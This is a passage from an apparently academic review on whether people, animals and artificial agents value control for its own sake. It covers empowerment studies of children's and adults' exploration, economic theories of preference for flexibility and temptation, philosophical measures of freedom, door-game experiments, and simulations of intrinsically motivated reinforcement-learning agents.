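For play, the children spread their choices about evenly over the three machines, as if they had picked at random. Both children and adults were more interested in the random machine for play than for work. If control were the main pleasure of playing, we would expect the opposite. Most adults still wanted the controllable machine for play, which is some evidence that they like control when they have no task to do. But they may also have thought that it would let them make more things.

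### What small children seem to want

In *Uncertainty-driven little alchemists*, Brändle, Kessler and colleagues (2024) found that children playing Little Alchemy relied less on empowerment and more on uncertainty than adults did, and that the difference shrank with age. A follow-up experiment ruled out the explanation that children have different ideas about which things go together. These results fit poorly with the view that people start life with a strong drive for control, at least if that drive is supposed to guide this kind of exploration. They make more sense if children first need to find out how things work.

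Much younger children do seem to care about having an effect. Yiu and colleagues describe old experiments in which infants could move a mobile by turning their heads. The infants kept doing it long after they had stopped watching the mobile, apart from a quick glance to check that it still worked, which suggests that they cared more about having an effect than about watching the mobile. In a more recent study, infants alternated between kicking and lying still. The pauses made the mobile move less but showed the infants what their kicks did, so they seem to have been testing their control.

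Toddlers may run such tests on themselves. Fascendini, Zhao and Vélez, in *Are two-year-olds intrinsically motivated to explore their own competence?*, gave 49 two-year-olds pairs of toys that were hard but not impossible for their age, such as a lock with a key. With one toy, parent and child took turns, so the child found out whether they could work it alone. With the other, the parent guided the child's hand, so the child did not find out. When the children could then play with both, they went first to the toy they had never worked alone in 62% of trials.

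If the toddlers simply wanted to try something new, the difficulty of the toy shouldn't matter, but a pilot with 11 children suggests that it does. They went first to the unproven toy in 60% of trials with easy toys, such as a rattle, and in 82% with medium or hard ones. With so few children, that difference could easily be chance. If the difference holds up, the toddlers were seeking knowledge of their own control, which is what empowerment gain rewards. An agent seeking empowerment itself, rather than a gain in it, would have gone back to whichever toy it already knew how to work.

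### Control as a way of learning

It can be hard to tell whether adults, too, want control or knowledge. In *Understand Intrinsic Motivation in Causal Learning Through Intrinsically Motivated Exploration*, Dai and Gopnik had about 40 people try to discover the hidden rule of a magic pot, and another 40 try to find out which features of an object set off a detector. The table shows the factor by which the odds of choosing a test, or of later answering correctly, changed when a measure rose by one standard deviation.

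| | Empowerment | Information gain | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pot: choosing a test | 1.49 | 1.12 | 1.10 |
| Pot: answering correctly | 1.41 | No clear effect | No clear effect |
| Detector: choosing a test | 1.56 | 1.36 | 0.87 |
| Detector: answering correctly | 2.10 | 1.66 | No clear effect |

Empowerment was the best predictor in every row. Its advantage is less secure for the pot, where the study measured information gain by counting how often people had tried something, which is closer to measuring novelty. The three measures together also barely improved the prediction of correct answers for the pot. More importantly, people were told to find the rule and earned a bonus for getting it right. An action with clear and varied effects makes a good experiment, so someone who cared only about the answer would also favour that action.

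Neither this comparison nor the studies of Little Alchemy and Crafter include learning progress. Lidayan and colleagues cite experiments in which people preferred tasks they were getting better at. People who get better at a game usually gain control over it too, so researchers who measure only one of these can easily credit it with the effect of the other.

### Choosing what to notice

People can also gain control by thinking about a situation in a more useful way. A child learning to cook does better with "bigger food needs longer" than with a full theory of chemistry. Dai, Gopnik and colleagues (2026), in *What Is Worth Representing?*, measure this with representational empowerment, which applies the usual formula to changes in an agent's own model of the world:

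Representational empowerment = max I(U; Z), over all possible P(U)

U is a series of edits to the model, such as adding or removing a rule, and Z is the resulting model. In practice, the researchers distinguish models only by which goals the agent can achieve with them. If an agent's edits can reliably produce four models that each let it achieve a different set of goals, it has 2 bits. A fifth model that lets it achieve the same goals as one of the four does not increase that number.

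In their experiment, 70 people explored how changing one flask's temperature, colour or weight affected other flasks. Before each action, they chose whether to see the results in coarse, medium or fine detail. Fine detail distinguished more values but was less reliable. Afterwards they had to bring certain flasks to target values. People chose medium detail 43% of the time, fine 38% and coarse 19%, and their use of medium rose from 35% to 46% over the four tasks. People who chose medium detail more often reached slightly more targets (r = 0.24).

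Representational empowerment predicted these choices of detail better than ordinary empowerment or information gain did. Simulations suggest that ordinary empowerment did worse because it always rates fine detail highest, even when that detail is too noisy to be useful. It does so because, as with the worthless dial, more values mean more distinguishable outcomes. Simulated learners that chose their level of detail by representational empowerment scored 0.70 out of 1 for working out which flasks affected which, compared with 0.43 for information gain and 0.38 for random choice.

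The new measure succeeds partly because it takes goals into account. From the second task on, people knew they would have to hit targets, so they had good reason to prefer whatever detail helped them do so, whether or not they cared about control. Ordinary empowerment, which ignores goals, was still the best predictor of which flask and property people chose to change. That is closer to what we would expect if people valued control for its own sake, but it accounted for little of the improvement in the model's predictions.

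## When is it rational to keep options open?

People who know exactly what they want need only the option that provides it. Other options are useful when what they want may change. Economists study how useful these options are by looking at choices between menus, which are sets of options from which someone will choose later. For example, a diner who books a restaurant for next week chooses a menu now and a dish at the meal.

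Suppose one restaurant serves only steak, another only fish, and a third serves both. Next week, a diner is equally likely to want steak or fish. The dish they want will be worth $20 to them, and the other $10. Either single-dish restaurant is then worth $15 on average, while the third is worth $20, so it makes sense to pay up to $5 for the choice. A diner who is 90% sure of wanting steak should pay at most $1, because the steak restaurant alone is already worth $19. A diner who is certain of wanting steak gains nothing from the choice.

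### Kreps's theorem

An outsider can't see the diner's possible moods, only which menus they prefer. Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, worked out when such preferences look like planning for uncertain tastes. In the usual notation, x ≽ y means that the diner likes menu x at least as much as menu y, x ~ y means that they are indifferent, and x ∪ y is the menu with all the dishes from both. Kreps's conditions, or axioms, are:

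- The diner can compare any two menus, and if x ≽ y and y ≽ z, then x ≽ z.
- Extra dishes never hurt. If x contains every dish in y, then x ≽ y.
- Dishes that add nothing to a menu still add nothing when the menu grows. If x ~ x ∪ y, then x ∪ z ~ x ∪ y ∪ z.

To see why the last condition is reasonable, suppose the restaurant also offers chicken, worth $17 to the diner in either mood. As the only dish on a menu, chicken is better than steak or fish, each worth $15 on its own. But chicken adds nothing to a menu that has both, because the diner would always order one of them instead. If the restaurant then adds pasta, chicken still adds nothing.

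Kreps proved that, with a finite number of dishes, a diner's preferences satisfy these conditions exactly when this formula ranks the menus in the same order:

V(x) = Σ max U(a, s)

The sum runs over possible future tastes s, and the maximum is over the dishes a in menu x. U(a, s) is the value of dish a under taste s, multiplied by the probability of that taste. For steak, U is 0.5 × $20 = $10 in the steak mood and 0.5 × $10 = $5 in the fish mood, so V is $15 for a menu with only steak. For a menu with both steak and fish, V is $10 + $10 = $20.

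If there is only one possible taste, the formula gives the value of the best dish on the menu, so {steak, fish} can't be strictly better than both {steak} and {fish}. On Kreps's account, a diner who strictly prefers it to each must be acting as if they had more than one possible taste. The result is striking because the conditions don't mention tastes or probabilities.

### Waiting before an irreversible step

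Options are also valuable when a decision is hard to undo and more information will arrive later. In 1974 Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, showed that even someone who doesn't mind risk then has a reason to delay an irreversible step.

Suppose a government can build a dam in a valley, and the dam would be worth $60 million if built now or $55 million if built in a year. The undammed valley is equally likely to be worth $100 million or nothing, and the government will learn which in a year. If it compares only damming now ($60 million) with never damming ($50 million on average), it will build the dam now. But waiting is worth $77.5 million on average, because the government can then preserve the valley if it is worth $100 million and build the dam if it is worth nothing.

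If no news were coming, waiting would be worth only $55 million, and the government should build now. So keeping an option open is worth paying for only if something might happen that would change the decision. The same is true of the gambler who prefers room H because token prices may change.

### Many tastes fit the same choices

Kreps's formula doesn't pin down which tastes the diner has in mind. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (2001), in *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space*, illustrate this with someone who always prefers a longer menu to a shorter one. Two quite different diners could have this preference:

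| Possible taste | Steak | Fish | Pasta |
|---|---|---|---|
| First diner, steak mood | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| First diner, fish mood | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| First diner, pasta mood | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Second diner, steak mood | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Second diner, fish mood | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Second diner, pasta mood | 0 | 1 | 2 |

Menus of one, two and three dishes are worth 4, 5 and 6 to the first diner and 3, 5 and 6 to the second. Both rank every menu by its length, although only the second diner cares which dish comes second.

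Dekel and colleagues solve this by putting lotteries on the menu, so that the two diners make different choices. Suppose a restaurant offers steak, or a surprise dish that is fish or pasta on the toss of a coin. It then adds a second surprise, which is steak or fish. The first diner never has a use for the new item, so the menu's value stays at 5. When the second diner is in the mood for fish, the new item is worth 1.5 and each of the others only 1, so the menu's value rises from 4.5 to 5.

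They prove that preferences over menus of this kind reveal a single set of possible tastes, provided that under each taste the diner values a lottery at the average value of its outcomes. The main condition is that the diner doesn't care whether the menu also lets them pick between its items at random. People can then be compared too. If one diner values extra dishes in every case where another does, and perhaps in more, the first diner's tastes that favour flexibility include all of the second's. (A later correction by Dekel, Lipman and colleagues strengthened the conditions for two of the paper's more specific formulas.)

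### When a shorter menu is better

Kreps assumed that extra options never hurt, but people sometimes avoid them. Gul and Pesendorfer (2001), in *Temptation and Self-Control*, describe someone who in the morning prefers a vegetarian lunch but knows that by lunchtime they will crave a hamburger. They may choose a vegetarian restaurant to keep the hamburger off the menu. Gul and Pesendorfer give a menu A the value

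U(A) = max [u(a) + v(a)] − max v(a)

Here u is how much the person wants a dish when there is no temptation, and v is how tempting the dish is. Both maxima are over the dishes on the menu. The person orders the dish with the highest u + v, and the cost of self-control is the difference in v between the most tempting dish and the one they order.

Suppose u is 10 for the vegetarian dish and 4 for the hamburger, while v is 0 and 3, respectively. The vegetarian dish alone is worth 10 and the hamburger alone is worth 4. With both on the menu, the person orders the vegetarian dish, but resisting the hamburger lowers the menu's value by 3, to 7. If the hamburger's v were 8 instead, the person would order the hamburger, and the menu would be worth only 4, the same as the hamburger alone.

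Gul and Pesendorfer's formula resembles Kreps's sum, but one of its two "tastes" has a minus sign. Dekel and colleagues' 2001 theory allows any number of tastes of either sign, which covers cases that Gul and Pesendorfer rule out by assuming that combining two menus never gives a menu worse than both. For example, a person who could resist a sweet snack or a salty one might find it worse to face both, because they don't know which they will crave. *Temptation-Driven Preferences* (Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini, 2009) examines what temptation can explain beyond this assumption.

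Besides temptation, Dekel and colleagues mention other reasons to prefer fewer options: a long menu may be tiring to analyse, and giving up an option can help in dealing with other people. Preferring fewer options for such reasons doesn't mean that a person dislikes control. Someone who books the vegetarian restaurant has fewer options at lunchtime, but in the morning they have more influence over what they will eat.

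### Is freedom worth more than what people do with it?

In all these theories, an option matters only because it might affect the person's later choice or the effort of making it. Many philosophers think this leaves something out. Klemisch-Ahlert (1993), in *Freedom of choice*, credits the economist Amartya Sen and others with distinguishing freedom's instrumental value from its intrinsic value. Sen's best-known example compares a person who fasts with one who starves. Both go without food, but only the first could have eaten, and Sen thinks this matters to how well their lives are going.

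If freedom is valuable in itself, it would help to know which of two menus offers more of it. *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice* (Pattanaik and Xu, 1990) approaches this with three plausible axioms. The first is that all menus with a single option offer equal freedom, since they offer no choice. The second is that two options offer more freedom than one. The third is that adding the same new option to two menus doesn't change which offers more.

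The only rule that satisfies these axioms is to count the options. Fish alone and pasta alone offer equal freedom, so {steak, fish} and {steak, pasta} do too. Steak alone and salad alone are also equal, so {steak, pasta} and {salad, pasta} are equal, and the same reasoning shows that all pairs of dishes offer equal freedom. Adding a third dish to any pair increases freedom, and the argument extends to menus of any length.

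Pattanaik and Xu themselves call the rule naive. It gives three spoiled dishes the same score as three good ones. It also treats three nearly identical steaks as offering more freedom than steak and fish. The trouble comes from the third axiom, because a new dish adds more to a menu that has nothing like it. Klemisch-Ahlert compares counting with a rule based on the range that the options cover, and with ways of settling conflicts between the two. If the dishes on one menu have a spiciness of 1, 2 and 3 and those on another have 1 and 10, counting favours the first and range favours the second. (Empowerment avoids the problem of exact copies, as when the casino adds more machines like H1, but it has no notion of two different outcomes being alike.)

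The philosopher Ian Carter argues that the amount of freedom a person has must be measured without considering how good their options are. Carter (2021), in *Grounding Equal Freedom*, distinguishes the value of being free to do a particular thing from freedom's "non-specific" value, the value of having freedom as such. Michael Garnett describes this distinction as standard among philosophers and economists. Carter's reason for ignoring the quality of options is that a measure that gave better options more weight would only add up the value of particular freedoms, so there would be no need to talk about freedom overall.

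Carter's reasoning resembles the case for leaving rewards out of empowerment, and it faces a similar difficulty. Robert Sugden objects that there is no neutral way to measure how much action a person has available. For example, ordering a steak could count as one option, or as three because the diner can have it rare, medium or well done. Carter replies that the measure must contain no ethical terms, but that there can be ethical reasons for choosing one such measure over another. He bases his own on the physical extent of the actions a person could perform.

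Freedom might have value regardless of what it is freedom to do because people don't know what they will want or what will be good for them. This gives them a reason to want more options even if they can't say which ones. *Hybrid Wellbeing and the Value of Freedom* defends an epistemic argument of this kind, but such an argument brings Carter's view close to Kreps's. Dekel and colleagues interpret their theory as a model of someone who can't list everything that might happen, yet chooses menus as if they had a list of possible tastes. On the epistemic argument, the value of freedom is non-specific, but it still depends on freedom being useful.

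Carter also makes the stronger claim that freedom has value independently of the actions it allows and of any other consequence. *The importance of liberty is not in its value* argues instead that people need freedom to do valuable things, but that freedom adds no further value to those things. A key to a library lets someone read the books, but having the key isn't a further good on top of the reading. The two views disagree about whether the diner who is certain to want steak has any reason to want fish on the menu as well. If Carter is right, the diner has at least some reason.

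### Paying to keep doors open

In *Keeping Doors Open*, Shin and Ariely (2004) used a computer game to test whether people behave like Kreps's diner. Players had 100 clicks and three doors, each leading to a room where every click paid a small random sum. Moving to another room used up a click. For some players, a door shrank each time they clicked elsewhere and disappeared permanently after 15 such clicks, unless they clicked on it in time.

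In the first experiment, with 157 people, all three rooms paid 3 cents a click on average. Players whose doors could vanish switched rooms 16.7 times, compared with 7.5 times for players whose doors were permanent. The first group lost 14% of what they could have earned by staying in one room, and the second group lost 8%. Players had to find out what the rooms paid, so some of this switching was sensible exploration.

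The next two experiments made that explanation less likely. In one, Shin and Ariely told some players that the rooms paid the same on average, or let them practise first. This reduced switching overall, but the threat of losing a door had much the same effect as before. Threatened players also more often went to another room, clicked there once and came back, which uses three clicks to get one more payment to learn from. In the other experiment, all players practised for 100 clicks, and some then paid a fee of 3 cents for every switch, on top of the lost click. Across players with and without the fee, threatened players still switched 13.3 times on average and the rest 5.4 times.

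The fourth experiment tested whether people wanted flexibility or disliked losing something. Some players could bring back a vanished door at any time for 0, 6 or 30 cents.

| Doors | Average switches |
|---|---|
| Permanent | 6.1 |
| Vanish for good | 12.8 |
| Vanish, free to bring back | 10.4 |
| Vanish, 6 cents to bring back | 13.0 |
| Vanish, 30 cents to bring back | 12.1 |

Players who could restore a door for free had the same options as players whose doors were permanent, but they switched doors far more. Shin and Ariely conclude that people were mostly trying to avoid losing a door. If so, the result also counts against an intrinsic liking for options, which would be equally satisfied in both groups. However, the 91 players were spread over five groups, so the experiment was too small to exclude a lesser role for flexibility. Players with free restoration did switch less than those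 whose doors vanished for good, though they were closer to that group than to the one with permanent doors.

### When people let options go

People seem to keep options open mainly when they can't tell which ones to give up. In *When to Walk Away*, Ejova, Navarro and Perfors (2009) gave 32 people nine doors and 300 clicks. When all the rooms gave 3 points on average and doors could vanish, players typically still had four to six doors at the end. They switched about four times in the last ten clicks, when there was almost nothing left to gain. When the rooms gave 1, 3 or 5 points, players found the better rooms and kept only one to three doors. Each group had only eight people, so these numbers are rough.

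People may also keep options open out of a habit that serves them well elsewhere. An animal eating the berries in one patch will soon need another, while someone learning the violin does better by sticking with it. In *Foraging for Alternatives*, Neth, Engelmann and Mayrhofer (2014) had 63 students play in three imaginary casinos. Rumour had it that the longer a player stayed in a room, the less the machines paid at the first casino and the more they paid at the second, while at the third the payouts did not change. In fact, staying longer had no effect on payouts at any of the casinos.

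The threat of losing a room increased switching most where students expected payments to run down. But even in the casino with supposedly steady payments, students switched 8.9 times under threat and 5.5 times without it. So students' expectations about payments explain the size of the effect, but perhaps not why it exists. Threatened students found the better rooms about as well as the others, so they lost money mainly through the cost of switching.

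The door game tests whether people will pay to keep their options, but not whether they prefer larger menus. The evidence on choices between menus is mixed. Grüner and Rohde's participants leaned towards the smaller menu, a single preselected lottery. In a 2018 experiment, Séverine Toussaert tempted participants with a story they could read during a tedious task. Between a quarter and a third preferred not to have access to the story, even though they expected to resist it, and almost all of those who faced the temptation did resist. Gul and Pesendorfer's theory predicts this pattern for people with self-control, but Kreps's theory can't accommodate it.

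### What a preference for larger menus can't reveal

Suppose a diner pays extra for a restaurant that serves both steak and fish. Kreps's theorem lets us describe them as unsure of their future taste, but it doesn't establish that they are. Someone who simply likes long menus also satisfies all of Kreps's conditions, so we can represent their choices with a list of possible future tastes even if they know they will order steak.

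Adding lotteries to menus helps identify the crudest version of this preference, which is to value a menu only by how many items it has. Someone with this preference would pay to add "steak or fish, on the toss of a coin" to a menu that already has both. This violates Dekel and colleagues' condition about random choice, because the person could toss a coin themselves.

A subtler liking for control passes even that test. In the casino, each machine is a lottery over colours, and a room is a menu of machines. Suppose a gambler will want exactly one of the three colours but doesn't yet know which, and each is equally likely. The formula then values each room at the average chance of getting a randomly named colour, which is one of the measures of control. A second gambler, who doesn't care about any colour but enjoys being able to get whichever one somebody names, would rank all possible rooms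 in the same order, so we couldn't distinguish the two gamblers by their choices between rooms.

Sadowski (2009), in *Conditional Preference for Flexibility*, points out that choices between menus also can't separate how likely a taste is from how strong it would be. A diner might pay $5 to have fish on the menu because there is a 50% chance that it will be worth $10 more to them than the other dishes, or a 10% chance that it will be worth $50 more. Sadowski proposes observing how choices between menus change when people receive information. For instance, if hot weather makes the diner want fish, a forecast of snow should reduce what they will pay to have it on the menu.

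Another remedy is to observe both which menu people choose and what they later choose from it. Ahn and Sarver show that, if people correctly anticipate their later choices, the two together can reveal how likely each taste is and how much the choice matters under each. A diner who pays for the option of fish and orders it half the time was probably unsure of their taste. One who pays for it every week and never orders it may like having the option, keep misjudging what they will want, or be insuring themselves against a rare but very strong craving. To tell these explanations apart, an experimenter would have to fix what the person will want, make sure they believe it, and see whether they still pay for the larger menu.

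## Why would an agent be built to want control itself?

A diner who follows Kreps's formula has to know what each dish would be worth under every taste they might have. That is easy with two moods and three dishes, but not for an animal that will live for years in changing surroundings. A simpler design would make control itself feel rewarding, so that the animal seeks it without working out what it might be for. The argument for this design has four steps:

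1. The agent doesn't know what it will want later.
2. Working out what each situation would be worth for every possible want is expensive.
3. Situations that offer more control, by some simple measure, are usually worth more on average across those wants.
4. An agent with limited time, memory and computing power therefore does better if it finds control rewarding.

Animals clearly face uncertainty about their wants, since hunger and thirst come and go. The rest of the argument needs more support.

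### A maze with five squares

Suppose a maze has five squares. C is a junction next to A, B and D. A and B are dead ends, and D leads to a third dead end, E. An agent chooses a square to wait on, and then a $10 prize appears somewhere in the maze. The prize loses $1 for each step the agent takes to reach it. At each step the agent can move to a neighbouring square or stay put.

| Waiting square | Squares within one step | Empowerment | Average prize, all squares equally likely | Average prize, 40% chance of E | Average prize, 60% chance of E |
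|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 4 | 2 bits | $9.00 | $8.75 | $8.50 |
| D | 3 | 1.58 bits | $8.80 | $8.85 | $8.90 |
| A or B | 2 | 1 bit | $8.40 | $8.05 | $7.70 |
| E | 2 | 1 bit | $8.20 | $8.65 | $9.10 |

When every square is equally likely to hold the prize, an agent that goes where its empowerment is highest will wait at C, which is also the best place to wait for the prize. But if the chance of the prize appearing at E rises above a third, D becomes better than C, and above a half, E becomes the best, even though no square in the maze offers less control.

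Empowerment and average worth always rank the squares in the same order if the prize keeps its full value for one step and then vanishes. The agent's average winnings are then $10 times the share of squares it can reach in one step, and empowerment also rises with the number of squares within reach. The same is true for longer deadlines, as long as the agent looks exactly that far ahead, its moves never fail, and all goals are equally likely and equally valuable. Otherwise the rankings can differ, as they sometimes did in Ruiz-Serra and colleagues' random environments, although they usually agreed.

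Empowerment can also be a poor guide to reward when an agent looks too few steps ahead. Suppose the corridor continues for four more squares beyond E, and the prize is again equally likely to be anywhere. C still has the highest one-step empowerment, but E is now in the middle of the maze and yields $7.89 on average, compared with $7.44 for C. An agent that looked three steps ahead would choose E, because it could reach eight of the nine squares from there and only six from C.

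### Is control any cheaper to work out?

If there are 20 things that an agent might or might not want, there are over a million combinations of wants to plan for. A measure of control that ignores wants avoids this problem, but it can also be hard to calculate. Salge and colleagues note that the number of action sequences grows exponentially with the number of steps. With five possible moves, there are about 9.8 million sequences of ten steps. In a maze where moves never fail, the agent can instead work outward one step at a time, marking the squares it could reach, which is much faster. This shortcut doesn't work when outcomes are uncertain. The agent also needs to know what its actions do before it can calculate the measure.

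The argument therefore needs a cheap approximation to empowerment. For cases where every action has a certain result, Salge and colleagues propose imagining a random sample of action sequences and counting the different states they lead to. With m sequences, the expected number of states found is roughly

Σ [1 − (1 − p(s))^m]

Here p(s) is the chance that a random sequence ends in state s. If ten end states are equally likely, 100 sequences will reach practically all of them. If one state has a 91% chance and the other nine have 1% each, 100 sequences will reach only about 6.7 on average. The method therefore underestimates control where most outcomes require a particular series of moves. Another approximation keeps only the sequences that contribute most to empowerment and joins them into longer ones. *Intrinsic Motivation in Dynamical Control Systems* (Tiomkin, Nemenman and colleagues,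 2024) gives an efficient method for a broader class of control problems.

An agent could avoid most of this calculation by learning which cues usually go with control, such as open ground or a full toolbox, and storing a value for them. It could also ignore control and store how much reward each place has brought, but a value for control also applies in places where the agent has never received a reward. For example, an animal entering an unfamiliar clearing can see how many paths lead out before it has found anything to eat there.

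### The best reward for a limited learner

It may seem odd to reward an agent for anything other than success. Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, show when this can help. They distinguish fitness, which is how well the agent's life goes by evolution's or a designer's standard, from the reward the agent learns from. The best reward function is the one that leads to the highest average fitness:

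r* = the r that maximises E[F(h)]

Here h is the history of an agent that spends its life learning from reward function r, F is the fitness of that history, and E[ ] is the average over the environments the agent might face. Since r could reward fitness directly, the best reward function does at least as well as one that does. It does better only if the agent has some limitation that the reward function can make up for.

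In one of their simulations, a bird looks for worms at the ends of three corridors. After it eats a worm, another appears at the end of a different corridor, but the bird can't see it from a distance. The bird's model of the world also takes no account of where it has recently been, so it keeps expecting worms where it found them before. Singh and colleagues compared three versions of the bird over 10,000 steps:

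| What the bird finds rewarding | Average worms eaten |
|---|---|
| Eating only | 1.1 |
| Nothing (it moves at random) | 60.5 |
| Eating, and doing things it hasn't done recently | 408.7 |

The simulated bird that was rewarded only for eating nearly always got stuck. The best reward function gave a weight of 0.99 to actions the bird hadn't taken recently and 0.15 to eating. A bird with a better memory would not have needed the reward for doing something it hadn't done recently.

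Another simulation comes closer to rewarding control. An agent lived in a grid with two boxes, and could get food only by opening a closed box and eating on the next step. In one version, no food appeared for the first half of its life. Singh and colleagues tried 54,000 reward functions. The best one penalized hunger less while a box was opening (−0.01 a step instead of −0.05), so the agent spent its early life playing with the boxes. By the time food appeared, it had learned to reach and open them. Agents rewarded only for eating mostly waited beside one box.

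These results support the idea that a limited agent can benefit from wanting a means to an end, but they don't show that the means should be control. The birds sought novelty, and the other agents liked opening boxes, which is control over one particular thing. Singh and colleagues didn't include a general measure of control, such as empowerment, among the rewards they tried.

### What evolution needs to correct

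Samuelson and Swinkels (2006), in *Information, evolution and utility*, ask why people care about things like food and sex as well as having descendants. They prove that someone who perfectly understood how the world works would leave more descendants by caring only about descendants. Valuing a means for its own sake is useful only when the agent misjudges its consequences.

In their model, an agent accepts or rejects an option. Success is worth 1 to the agent, and accepting the option brings an extra utility, y, whatever happens next. The agent estimates that accepting changes its chance of success by δ, and accepts if y + δ is above zero. The true change is Δ. The best value of y satisfies

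E[Δ | δ = −y] = 0

In words, the agent should be undecided exactly when accepting makes no difference on average.

Their examples concern food and sex, but we can apply the model to control. Suppose an animal can dig a second exit from its burrow. Digging is risky, and the animal doesn't fully appreciate the exit's benefits. If it estimates that the exit would change its chance of survival by δ, the true change is, on average, 0.1 + 0.5δ. This is zero when δ is −0.2. Evolution should therefore make the animal value having a second exit at a bonus of 0.2, added to its estimate, so that it digs unless the estimate is below −0.2. If the animal's estimates were less informative and the true change were 0.1 + 0.25δ on average, the best bonus would be 0.4.

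So the best bonus depends on the animal's mistakes, not on how valuable exits are. If animals correctly judged the value of a second exit, the best bonus would be zero, even if the exit often saved their lives. Samuelson and Swinkels make the same point about courtship, which needs no value of its own if the agent likes sex and knows what leads to it. By this reasoning, people should value control for its own sake only to the extent that their ancestors failed to foresee its uses. Only mistakes in close decisions count, because a small bonus doesn't change a decision the agent was already sure about.

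An inherited desire for control might also reflect information that the individual lacks. SFU's *Biology and the Arguments of Utility*, a seminar abstract, suggests that people value food itself because a long evolutionary history has established that food is good, while each individual knows where to find it. Similarly, many generations could establish that having options tends to help, even if nobody could predict which options an individual would need.

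Leotti and colleagues argue that natural selection produced a need for control. They point out that, in captivity, species with larger natural ranges show more repetitive behaviour, such as pacing, and more of their young die. Giving captive animals access to an extra area reduces the pacing and lowers their stress hormones. We would expect this if animals need control, but a larger enclosure also gives them more space and more to do.

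### Combining control with a goal

Agents usually have some goal already, and have to decide how much of it to give up for the sake of later ones. Catenacci Volpi and Polani, in *Goal-Directed Empowerment*, measure how much control an agent can keep while it pursues a goal:

Goal-directed empowerment = max I(A; S′), over all P(a) for which the average Q(s, a) is high enough

A is now a series of actions, S′ is the state it leads to, and Q is the reward the agent can expect if it then takes the best route to the goal. μ sets how much weight the goal gets. In a nine-by-nine maze, an agent that chose its next two moves to have as much influence as possible had 1.93 bits of influence on average, but this added the equivalent of 1.78 steps to its route to the goal. As μ rises, both the influence and the added steps fall to zero.

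Catenacci Volpi and Polani tested whether keeping options open is worth a longer route when goals change. The shortest route to the goal went through a narrow tunnel, where an agent has few options. One agent took the tunnel, and another, with a low μ, took a longer, more open route. After five to eight steps, the goal moved to a random square. Over 10,000 runs, the agent on the open route did "not perform worse" than the other and "might be slightly better".

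That result is weak because the researchers counted rewards only after the goal had moved. The comparison leaves out how much worse the longer route would be if the goal stayed where it was. On the other hand, the goal moved only once, so the agent had only one chance to benefit from flexibility.

When the goal is known and fixed, wanting control can keep an agent from reaching it. In another maze with a tunnel, an agent with a μ of 0.03 stopped at the tunnel's entrance and stayed there. With a μ of 0.04, it stopped one square further in. With a μ of 0.17, it went through the tunnel and reached the goal.

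A liking for control can also make an agent delay a choice. In a maze with two goals, agents walked along a line of squares between the goals and turned toward one only when they had to. Waiting would be useful if one of the goals might disappear. After turning, an agent with a μ of 6.7 accepted a small penalty to avoid squares where its moves often failed. With a μ of 10.2, the agent crossed those squares.

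### Preparing for an unknown reward

An agent can also prepare for unknown goals by practising different ways of behaving, which AI researchers call skills. Many algorithms choose skills so that an observer could tell from the agent's state which skill it was using. They do this by maximising I(S; Z), the mutual information between the state S and the skill Z. This is the formula for empowerment, with skills in place of single actions.

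Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine (2021), in *The Information Geometry of Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, prove that the skills that maximise I(S; Z), the mutual information between states and skills, are the best preparation for the worst case. Suppose an agent starts with some way of dividing its time between states, and an opponent then picks the reward function that will be hardest for it to adapt to. The agent's best starting point is to divide its time as those skills do on average.

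For example, suppose an agent could learn to spend all its time in any one of three places. If it starts by dividing its time equally, it has to change its behaviour by log₂ 3 = 1.58 bits, whichever place turns out to have the reward. If it starts by spending 80% of its time in one place and 10% in each of the others, the change is only 0.32 bits if the reward is in its favourite place, but 3.32 bits if it is elsewhere. Dividing its time equally therefore minimises the largest change it might have to make.

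This is the closest thing to a proof that control prepares an agent for whatever it may want, but it covers the worst case, not the average one. An agent that was fairly sure where the reward would be should spend more time there. The proof also assumes that the agent can shift its time between states directly, without exploring to find out which actions do so. The skills are also not enough for every task. Eysenbach and colleagues show that these algorithms usually learn at most one distinct skill per state, although the number of behaviours that are best for some reward can grow exponentially with the number of states.

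### When a liking for control backfires

Keeping options available often takes resources. Suppose a cook owns ten spare gadgets that each cost $2 a month to store. Each has a 5% chance of being needed in any month, and saves $30 when it is. Together they save $15 a month on average but cost $20 to store, so a cook who cares only about the money would get rid of them. A cook who also values each option at more than 50 cents a month will keep them all. Some of Singh and colleagues' agents made a similar mistake. Their reward functions led them to keep both boxes open even more often than the best reward function did, but they neglected to eat.

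An agent that wants control may also pursue control over things that don't matter, such as which slot a casino token falls into. Evolution may reduce this problem by limiting what animals notice. Salge and colleagues describe simulations in which each sensor carried a penalty, and the sensors that added too little empowerment disappeared. But people can still notice many things that don't affect their lives.

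Salge and colleagues also point out that evolution can favour a drive that helps on average, even if it reliably does harm in some circumstances, so examples of people paying for useless control are compatible with their argument. This makes the argument hard to refute, especially since almost any taste might have been useful to somebody's ancestors. A stronger test would be to predict where the taste for control should be weak. Samuelson and Swinkels' model, for instance, implies that people should place little intrinsic value on kinds of control whose uses their ancestors could easily foresee.

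### Wanting to keep moving

A rival theory starts from variety. Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues (2022), in *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space*, propose that agents try to do as many different things, and visit as many different states, as they can over their future. They call this the maximum occupancy principle. The value of a state is

V(s) = expected Σ γᵗ [α H(A | s) + β H(S′ | s, A)]

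The sum runs over future time steps t. H(A | s) measures how varied the agent's actions are, H(S′ | s, A) measures how unpredictable their results are, and α and β are weights. Food has no value in itself, but an agent that starves can no longer act, so it has a reason to eat. *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization* (2025) notes that this reverses the usual account, in which curiosity evolved because it helps agents get rewards.

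Simulated agents that seek variety behave differently from those that seek empowerment. In a grid of four rooms with food in each, variety seekers visited every room, and went straight to food when their energy was low. Empowerment seekers went back and forth between the middle of a room and its food. When the task was to keep a pole balanced on a moving cart, empowerment seekers held it upright, while variety seekers let it swing from side to side. *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (Mylonas and Moreno-Bote, 2026) found a similar contrast when agents couldn't see from a distance whether two food sources were full. Variety seekers moved between the sources, and empowerment seekers mostly stayed near one.

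An agent with β above zero may also be attracted to noise. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues made the effects of actions unpredictable in one of the four rooms. Agents with a higher β spent more time in that room, but agents that gave more weight to the future spent less, because they couldn't reliably get food there.

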